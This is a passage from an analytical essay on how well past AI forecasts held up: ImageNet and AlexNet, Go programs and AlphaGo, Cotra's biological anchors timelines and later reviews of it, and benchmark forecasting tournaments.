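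Two results give only one yearly change, so she couldn't have estimated the noise either. The organisers also changed some categories after 2010 and again after 2011. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) treats the years as comparable because the number of categories and training pictures stayed the same. That is reasonable for a fall from 28.2% to 6.7%, but slightly easier categories could explain much of a 2.4-point fall.

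The runner-up in 2012 had an error of about 26%, so the older methods did not improve that year. The forecaster would have overestimated the technique she was extrapolating and underestimated the progress of the field as a whole. One more year of data would not have fixed her forecast either. If she had assumed after AlexNet that the error would keep falling at its average percentage rate since 2010, she would have predicted 7.3% for 2015, twice the actual figure.

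The organisers ended this part of the contest in 2017, when the winning error rate was 2.25%. Researchers kept using its images to measure how much less compute newer networks needed, and those measurements were later used in a well-known forecast made in 2020.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A weaker player can start with several extra stones on the board, and this handicap gives a rough measure of a program's strength. Nick Wedd's site computer-go.info lists public matches between people and the leading programs of the day, including these:

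| Date | Program | Opponent | Program's handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath | Three young amateurs | 17 stones | Program won 3–0 |
| November 1997 | HandTalk | Three trainee professionals | 11 stones | Program won 2–1 |
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, professional | 9 stones | Program won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, top-ranked professional | 4 stones | Program won |
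| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho, top-ranked professional | 4 stones | Program won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho | 3 stones | Program lost |

Single games are weak evidence, and people who had studied a program could often beat it easily, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Go programs improved slowly around 2000, when trainee professionals gave them a nine-stone handicap and still won all nine games in three years of matches. The programs improved quickly from 2008 to 2012, and then progress stalled.

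Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers adopted from 2006, explains the years of fast progress. In the first of its two steps, the program judges a position by playing it out to the end many times with more or less random moves and counting how often each side wins. This method doesn't need a formula for judging positions, and programmers had never found a good one for Go.

Second, the program decides which moves deserve more of these trial games, and builds a tree of the most promising replies, replies to those, and so on. A common rule, called UCT, is to try next the move with the highest value of:

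w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of trial games in which the program has tried the move, w is how many of them it won, N is the number of trial games from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has played 100 trial games. Move A won 48 of 80, so it scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84. Move B won 10 of 20, but it scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next. The second term favours moves that the program has barely tested. This term shrinks as the results come in, and most of the trial games go to the better moves.

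The new method also made additional hardware more useful. In computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Wedd writes that faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, but that programmers could then spread the new search over many processors. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* likewise describes Moore's law as working in the programmers' favour again. A forecast of Go strength based on the price of computing would have been wrong before 2006 but roughly right for some years afterwards.

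### How long the experts thought it would take

Forecasts of when a program would beat the best Go players varied widely. The policy researcher Miles Brundage collected several in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which appeared the day before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had told Wired it would take another decade or so. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, said it would take five years at most. Alex Champandard recalled that game AI experts at a meeting around that time had agreed it could happen sooner if Google or a similar company made a concerted effort.

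Brundage warns that nobody had surveyed experts properly, so the claim that they all expected another decade rests on selected quotations. He also cites the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the progress of Go programs and concluded that they would surpass the best humans in four years, which was only about a year too early.

That success looks less impressive if we redo the calculation at other dates. Programs needed nine stones in August 2008 and four in March 2012. At that pace they would have needed none by early 2015. But in March 2015 they still needed four, and the average pace since 2008 then implied mid-2020. This calculation is crude, with one or two games at each end, but it suggests that Yamashita was partly lucky. The trend he had extended slowed down after 2012, and then a new technique sped progress up enough to offset the delay.

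### Was AlphaGo a jump or a bigger budget?

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search, one to propose promising moves and one to estimate who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained them on a large collection of human games and on games the program played against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

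The president of the British Go Association called AlphaGo's first result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Handicaps give a rough idea of its size. AlphaGo closed a gap of four stones in the year after March 2015, which would have taken more than five years at the average pace since 2008. The jump therefore put it at least four years ahead of that pace, about as far as AlexNet's did. Measured against the flat stretch from 2012 to 2015, the jump can't be expressed in years, because programs would never have caught up at that pace.

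Brundage argues that much of the jump came from spending. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He found no other Go program then in use that ran on more than about 36 processors, and only Facebook's definitely used graphics chips. Go programs had occasionally run on big machines before, though. MoGo won its August 2008 game on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores, according to computer-go.info. Hardware alone took AlphaGo from a rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 99% of the games. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than other Go teams.

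Hardware can't be the whole explanation. DeepMind reported that its networks played about as well as the best older programs even without looking ahead. Other programs had also improved quickly once their developers added neural networks. Facebook's program gained two or three grades within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen reached a new high on a public server in January 2016. This supports the view that neural networks mattered, but it also makes AlphaGo less surprising.

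Grace (2020), in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best player, which she says they reached in 2017. This doesn't settle how sudden the last part of that improvement was. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers a related claim of a jump by AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that played several games. AI Impacts had not investigated that claim, and it argues that one such jump among many AI results would be weak evidence about the next.

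Both explanations suggest that the trend before 2015 contained little information about what a rich company would achieve if it tried, because the trend came mostly from small teams, many with modest hardware. Brundage suggests tracking progress separately for different levels of hardware, data and effort. Champandard's colleagues had made a forecast of that kind, about what would happen if a company like Google made the effort, and it held up well.

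Once people knew the technique, extrapolation worked again. Brundage extended the curve relating AlphaGo's strength to its hardware, allowing for about five minutes of thought per move instead of two seconds, and got an estimate near Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. AlphaGo's 4–1 win supports his forecast, but DeepMind had also improved the program since October, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from extra thinking time.

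### When did the break happen?

Training compute also began to grow faster around this time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* fits a doubling time of 21.3 months to the years from 1952 to 2010, based on only 19 systems, and 5.7 months to the years from 2010 to 2022, based on 72. The likely ranges are 17 to 29 months and 4 to 9 months, so there is little doubt that growth sped up. It is less certain how far off a forecast made in 2010 would have been if it had extended the earlier trend to 2022. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 65,000 using the paper's rounder doubling times of 18 and six months, and by a factor of about 370,000 using the fitted ones.

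The date of the change is also unclear. Jaime Sevilla and his coauthors saw no sudden jump in the data, and they got nearly the same doubling times whether they dated the start of the deep learning era to 2010 or 2012.

An analyst at the time would have found it even harder. At those doubling times, the new trend pulls away from the old one by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If notable systems from the same year often differ tenfold in compute, that variation would hide the gap between the trends after one year. After three years the gap would be about 25-fold, and the analyst might start to believe that the trend had changed.

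Years later, analysts still disagreed about the new rate of growth in compute. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated from 15 systems that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years, because the largest model of 2020 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues explain the conflict by separating ordinary systems from a few very large ones, starting with AlphaGo. Compute for the very large systems doubled about every ten months. But they sorted the systems by intuition and justified the split afterwards, and they admit that other readings are possible.

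AlexNet looks like a turning point largely because of what other teams did next. In the autumn of 2012, it was one good result by one team, on a test with two earlier winners. A forecaster then had to judge whether others could repeat the result, whether the method would work beyond photographs, and whether it would keep improving.

### What people could have known

A forecaster in 2010 could have named the success of neural networks as a possible outcome, because they were an old idea in both image recognition and Go. Researchers had used convolutional networks to recognise images since at least 1998. The Chessprogramming wiki lists several attempts to use neural networks in Go long before 2014, when two teams independently trained deep convolutional networks to choose moves.

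Few people seem to have predicted when neural networks would succeed, though, and most experts had chosen to work on other methods. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of deep learning, later wrote that the mainstream of the field had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. The teams that entered in 2010 and 2011 wanted to win, and none of them chose a deep network. If asked, those experts would probably have given neural networks a low probability of success.

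A few people could resolve some of this uncertainty. The labelled pictures had been available since 2009, and AlexNet's creators trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. A team with the right skills could have run much the same experiment a year or two earlier. In Go, DeepMind knew the answer in October 2015 but didn't announce it until late January 2016, so outsiders spent almost four months forecasting something that had already happened.

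For everyone else, it was what Knight called an estimate. It was also a mild form of radical uncertainty in Kay and King's sense, because people could name the outcome but, as with Keynes's copper price, had no good basis for giving it a probability. In 2011 one forecaster might have given deep learning a 5% chance of winning the next ImageNet contest and another 30%, and no one could have told from the contest's two-year record which of them had judged better.

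## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

Forecasters who wanted to predict human-level AI from the price of computation had no equivalent of Kasparov's chess rating, so Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to use biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI would take. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She posted her answer in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were "very much in flux".

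Many people relied on them anyway. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, cite a 2023 survey in which Cotra's report ranked second among the sources of people's views on AI timelines, after their own reasoning.

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, separates her forecast into an estimate of the compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms and an estimate of the compute a developer could afford in each later year.

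### From brains to FLOP

Human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asked how much calculation it took to "train" one. The answer depends on what counts as training. She used six interpretations, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | As much calculation as one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
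| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from tasks of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much calculation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
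| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on estimates of the computation done in nature. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra estimated how much computation a brain does while a person grows up, then raised the figure because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also raised it because the original figure would have implied a good chance that systems of the time were already transformative, which they clearly weren't.

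To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total of 10^41 FLOP, spread over 500 million years, comes to about 6,000 operations a second for each animal. Ahuja and Schmidt checked this against the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. If living things had used all of it for computation as efficiently as a human body does, they could have done at most 2 × 10^40 FLOP. Cotra's figure is therefore probably too high, but a fivefold error is small on this scale.

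The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight and, as Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* points out, drive most of the result. They start with a network about as powerful as a brain and ask how much training it needs:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation the network does per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, for text). D is the number of examples it must learn from, which Cotra took from the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had just published. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before anyone can tell whether an adjustment made the network better or worse. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and could be months for running a business.

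Suppose F is 10^16 and D is 2 × 10^13. Training then takes 2 × 10^29 FLOP with a horizon of one second, and 2 × 10^35 FLOP with a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days. Nobody knew which horizon was right, and Cotra called the choice of horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

Ajeya Cotra reserved 10% for "none of these", but this covers only the possibility that more compute is needed than her anchors suggest. Apart from the 5% she gave the lifetime anchor, she assigned little probability to a technique that would need much less compute than a brain-like network.

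### From FLOP to dates

Cotra then projected three trends to estimate what a developer could afford. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments, quote her reasons at length.

- **Spending:** The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. After that, spending would grow until it reached 1% of the largest national economy. Cotra based this ceiling on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.
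- **Chip prices:** The price of a calculation would halve every 2.5 years or so, until it was a million times lower. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018, but Cotra gave more weight to the older, faster trend, partly because it had survived "more than one change" of hardware paradigm.
- **Algorithms:** The compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.

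Her forecast for 2040 illustrates the method. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. By 2040, the price of compute would have halved eight times, so a dollar would buy 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and $100 billion would buy about 2.6 × 10^30. If better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given task eight times, this would be equivalent to 256 times as much compute with 2020 algorithms, or 6.6 × 10^32 FLOP. The chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2040 is the share of the requirement distribution below this number. That share includes most of the lifetime anchor, about half of the short-horizon and genome anchors, and a small part of the medium-horizon anchor, which adds up to roughly 20%.

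Cotra's full calculation gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She also said that the model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the early years, when regulation or other obstacles could cause delays, and understated it in the later years, because by then researchers would probably have found other routes to it. She therefore considered a paradigm change but did not include it in the calculation.

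### The revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and gave a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. This implies that the chance rises by an average of almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but by only 1 point a year from 2040 to 2050. Some readers found this drop in the yearly rate too steep. Cotra replied that spending could not keep growing so fast for decades, though she wasn't confident about when that growth would slow.

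Her first listed reason was a change in the target. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, since it would quickly help develop the remaining capabilities. Such a model could be smaller and learn from shorter tasks.

She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. A better chip came out just after she finished, large companies paid less than the public rental price, and developers used more of each chip's capacity than she had assumed. She estimated these corrections at factors of about 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which multiply to more than nine.

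Another of Cotra's adjustments, to the scaling law, exposes an oddity in the model. The 2020 law implied that a network a thousand times bigger needed about 250 times as much data, while the 2022 law of Hoffmann and colleagues implied a thousand times as much. Because Cotra fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, the new law raised her estimate of the compute required. But Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to train a model to a given level with less compute, so one commenter asked why their discovery should push human-level AI further away. It does so because the size of the network stays fixed in the model and everything else is adjusted to fit it. If a smaller network with more data could do the same work, the estimate should have fallen instead.

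### What later reviewers found

Nobody can score the forecast yet. Even transformative AI before 2030 wouldn't refute it, since Cotra gave that an 8% chance. Reviewers instead compare her median with newer forecasts, which may also be wrong, or compare her inputs with what happened, which is a better test.

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI systems speeding up AI research. Better models produce better algorithms sooner, and those algorithms produce better models. This feedback moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that it can't explain why progress has been faster than the original forecast, because the feedback had barely begun to have an effect by February 2026.

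Scott Alexander, who wrote that review, mainly blames the estimate of algorithmic progress. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which drew on Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what AI companies planned to do next. On these figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, as developers used 3.6 times as much physical compute each year and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Alexander says Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms improving by 30% a year.

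The number 3.6 is easy to misread here because it is both Epoch's figure for physical compute and the earlier forecasters' figure for everything combined. Cotra's assumptions combine to about 7-fold growth a year until 2025, while spending caught up with what companies could afford, and about 2.5-fold a year after that. The average over the first twenty years is a little over 3-fold, so 3.6 is an acceptable summary.

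The difference between 3.6 and 10.7 has a large effect on the date. GPT-3 used on the order of 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is near 10^35, a gap of 12 powers of ten. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to close it is:

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
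| The same, but with algorithms improving 1.7-fold | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving 3.0-fold | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| All of Epoch's rates | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone therefore removes almost nine of the ten years. An error in a yearly rate has such a large effect because it compounds. Over twenty years, the difference between 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold progress per year grows to a factor of about 18 million.

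When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the approach was sound, since many forecasters now expect a date close to 2030. But those forecasts aren't independent of the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, wrote in reply to Cotra's draft that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on its model.

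I also think Alexander underrates how much the anchors matter. He argues that the choice between horizons matters little compared with a gap of 12 powers of ten. But the medians for short and long horizons are five powers of ten apart, which takes nine years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth and about five at 10.7-fold. Kokotajlo has said that if he replaces only the distribution of required compute with one he finds reasonable, and leaves algorithmic progress unchanged, the median is around 2030.

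### One study of image classifiers

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. The compute needed fell 44-fold over that period, which they summarised as halving about every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year.

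Cotra then slowed this rate down. She argued that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like ImageNet, but not on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, because nobody had trained one. Progress might also have to come separately in vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible, but she admitted there was "massive room for judgment", and that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Using the study's own rate would have shortened the 22 years in the table to 18. The remaining error came from the study itself. It measured progress at matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task, and later research found much slower progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones.

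Two critics had noticed the weakness before the reviews. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model added little to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost in passing, but it turned out to matter more than his main complaint. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also objected that using fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, rather than distributions, made the model overconfident.

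The table shows the effect of Hobbhahn's change. Cotra used a single value for algorithmic progress, which put all the probability on 2042 as the date for closing the gap. If Cotra had given equal chances to progress of 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3.0-fold a year, the corresponding dates of 2042, 2038 and 2033 would each have had a third of the probability.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Epoch's 3.0-fold figure is also an uncertain estimate. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by comparing models from different years that used similar amounts of compute. This method gives biased results if developers with more compute also tend to have better or worse algorithms.

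Suppose that in one year a small team has 1 unit of compute and a rich team has 10, and the rich team's algorithms are twice as efficient. A year later, both teams have ten times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient. To hold compute equal, a researcher compares the rich team's old model with the small team's new one, which each used 10 units. She will find that efficiency rose only 1.5-fold, although both teams improved 3-fold. If the small team's algorithms had instead been twice as efficient as the rich team's, she would have found a 6-fold rise.

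Simulations from 2025 suggest that this kind of selection can distort an estimate by up to a factor of four. Weak evidence also suggests that Epoch's estimate for language models is too high by a factor of nine. If physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year but algorithms improved only 1.5-fold, closing the gap of 12 powers of ten would take about 16 years, and Alexander's explanation would be much weaker.

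It isn't clear that algorithmic progress has a single rate. Measuring how much less compute developers need to match an old result misses new abilities that the old methods could not have produced with any amount of compute. Kokotajlo made this point against Cotra's downward adjustment. It also applies to effective compute in general, which assumes that better algorithms are equivalent to more compute.

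### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method itself. As Alexander tells it, Yudkowsky didn't believe we could infer what a machine will need from the brain's computation, and he expected some new technique to make the forecast irrelevant. By analogy, an engineer in 1900 couldn't have built a useful aeroplane with any amount of material, but by 1920 engineers knew how.

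He also had an argument about dates. If deep learning would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would have thirty years to find something better, and probably would. Transformative AI could therefore come early in two ways, and Cotra had calculated only one of them. Suppose we accept her 47% by 2050 for the current approach and add an independent 30% chance that a new technique gets there first:

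P(by 2050) = 1 − (1 − 0.47) × (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.63

The direction of the change is hard to dispute, and Cotra had made a similar point about the later years. But the size of the change depends on the 30%, which I made up and could not have derived from the biology or the compute trends.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still defended the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If Cotra's question is when brute force would be enough, a cleverer technique can only bring the date forward, so her answer still works as a rough latest date. On that reading, Yudkowsky's objection does not undermine the method. Many people, though, used 2050 as a best guess rather than a latest date.

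Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect transformative AI before 2050 but wrong about the reason. Yudkowsky predicted a paradigm shift, but Alexander writes that "no such shift has occurred" and that deep learning itself improved faster than Cotra had assumed. He sees a change in the rate of progress around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but considers it too small to be the shift Yudkowsky predicted and unlikely to explain much of Cotra's error.

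A LessWrong user replied that this is exactly what Yudkowsky was talking about. The user argued that reasoning models account for much of the recent speed-up and that they changed the relationship between compute and results, which is the one thing Cotra's model relied on. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that using more compute to answer questions soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

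The dispute is partly about what counts as a paradigm change. Alexander himself includes reasoning models among the landmarks of AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. They are at least partly a paradigm change, because Cotra's formula, like the scaling laws, has no term for compute spent on answering. But they are much less of a break than the aeroplane of 1920, because developers built them from the same kind of networks Cotra had assumed and trained them on the same kind of chips.

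### A wrong number or a wrong frame?

Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress was already too slow before any new technique arrived, which is good evidence that the forecast's main error was in that number. By August 2022, a commenter on Cotra's update had heard from Jaime Sevilla that algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year, and a paper from that year on image classifiers estimated that the required compute was halving every nine months. Both rates were more than twice as fast as Cotra had assumed, and both estimates came two years before the first reasoning model. Another commenter pointed out that the paper Cotra had used, by Hernandez and Brown, reported faster progress for some transformers and game-playing systems.

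That makes the error largely resolvable. About four of the nine years came from Cotra's decision to slow down the published rate, which she could have quickly reconsidered. The other five depended on measurements of language models that hardly existed in 2020. Someone could have started on those measurements, but a careful forecaster would probably have ended up with a wide range of rates rather than the right one.

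More effort might not have improved the forecast as much as it seems in hindsight. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including 80 with excellent forecasting records, to predict several of the quantities in Cotra's model. With the skilled forecasters' numbers, the model gave only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. As Hadshar notes, some of these forecasts were already wrong by 2023, although the forecasters had two more years of data than Cotra. One team expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost about $25 million, half of what Epoch estimates OpenAI had spent on GPT-4 in 2022. In another case, most of a team used outdated chip prices because they hadn't found the current ones, which were available.

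The case that the frame failed is weaker but still open. The model rests on an estimate of the compute needed for a transformative system, which nobody can check until such a system exists. Cotra's first reason for changing her mind was that she had set the target too high, which no research on algorithms would have revealed. The frame is also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. Kokotajlo praised it because users who think data matters more than compute can enter different numbers. But a forecaster can also record any invention afterwards as a large gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that the model seems to have allowed for it all along.

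A fair test would have to specify the gain in advance. If developers build a transformative system after effective compute has grown by roughly 12 powers of ten, at rates measured beforehand, the framework will have worked and only one of Cotra's parameters will have been wrong. If they build one much sooner with a method whose efficiency nobody could have estimated, or pass 10^37 effective FLOP without building one, Yudkowsky's complaint about the anchors will look right, and better data on algorithms would not have corrected the forecast.

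## Benchmark forecasts of 2021 to 2025 and how they resolved

Nobody can score Cotra's forecast yet, but forecasters have also predicted AI benchmark scores one to three years ahead, and we now know many of the results. Most forecasters gave probabilities, so we can check how far off their central estimates were and whether their ranges were wide enough. Some of the forecasts were made before reasoning models arrived in 2024 and resolved afterward.

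### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters competed for $5,000 per test on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities.

MATH is a set of problems from mathematics competitions, for which a system has to write its own answers. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which DeepMind compared Chinchilla with Gopher. The other two tests measured how well programs recognised actions in short videos and small pictures that someone had altered to fool them. In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

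| Test | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% | Far upper tail |
| Videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Towards the upper end |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Towards the lower end |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in the first year, but it rose by 43. Their central forecast did not pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that pace surprisingly fast.

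Steinhardt considered whether the Hypermind forecasters were simply bad at predicting benchmarks, but others did no better. The forecaster Eli Lifland had published his own distribution for MATH, and the result was even further out in its tail than in Hypermind's. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

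The new record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. Minerva wrote out its working, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. The results that forecasters had seen in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had used neither method, and the forecasters had assumed that the next year's best attempt would be similar. Minerva was still a transformer trained to predict text, so the change was much smaller than a new paradigm.

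They could have checked that assumption. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that few people had yet tried MATH, and that scores on an older language test, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Someone could have collected many such cases and used them as a reference class for new tests. The commenter thought, admittedly in hindsight, that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance. Forecasters could therefore, in principle, have resolved much of the uncertainty about MATH, at least enough to learn how wide their range should be.

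### A missed median and a narrow range

Google released Minerva's result on the day the 2022 question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, even though the state of AI would have been the same.

A good forecast of a record like this needs to put probability on two separate ranges of scores. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that nobody would seriously attempt MATH within the year, leaving the score near 10%, and a 30% chance that somebody would, with any score from 20% to 70% equally likely. Her median would still have been close to 10%, but she would have given a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) to scores above 50%.

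Her median would have missed by as much as Hypermind's did, but her probabilities would still have been respectable. A forecaster should expect half of all outcomes to fall above her median, some of them far above it, but only one in a hundred to fall above her 99th percentile. The logarithmic score reflects this difference by assigning a penalty of −ln(p) when an outcome given probability p occurs. For a benchmark score above 50%, the two-humped forecast would receive a penalty of 2.1, while a forecast with the same median that gave such scores a one-in-a-thousand chance would receive 6.9.

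The ranges were narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited their width. Lifland had written in his notes on MMLU, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of width). He later guessed that without the limit, there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result. On MATH he hadn't used the full width available. He would have given high scores more weight if the software had let him enter a distribution with several peaks, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

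### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered a larger set of forecasts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were the same people whose forecasts of spending and chip prices would have delayed Cotra's date. Some were experts in AI or other risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting general political and economic questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

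The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

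The experts' forecasts for the three tests are not bad, since an outcome with a 25% chance happens one time in four. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is much harder to defend, especially as they could have left more probability for fast progress by a route they couldn't describe. Steinhardt's contest had already shown how quickly mathematics scores could rise, and reasoning models arrived between the forecast and the result.

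General forecasting skill didn't help much with the AI questions. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Adjusting every forecast towards faster technological progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made these less accurate.

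Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules across the 38 questions, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. As the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting no change would have been a terrible forecast for MATH, so this result is only weak evidence that simple rules beat experts at forecasting AI.

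### Errors that arrive together

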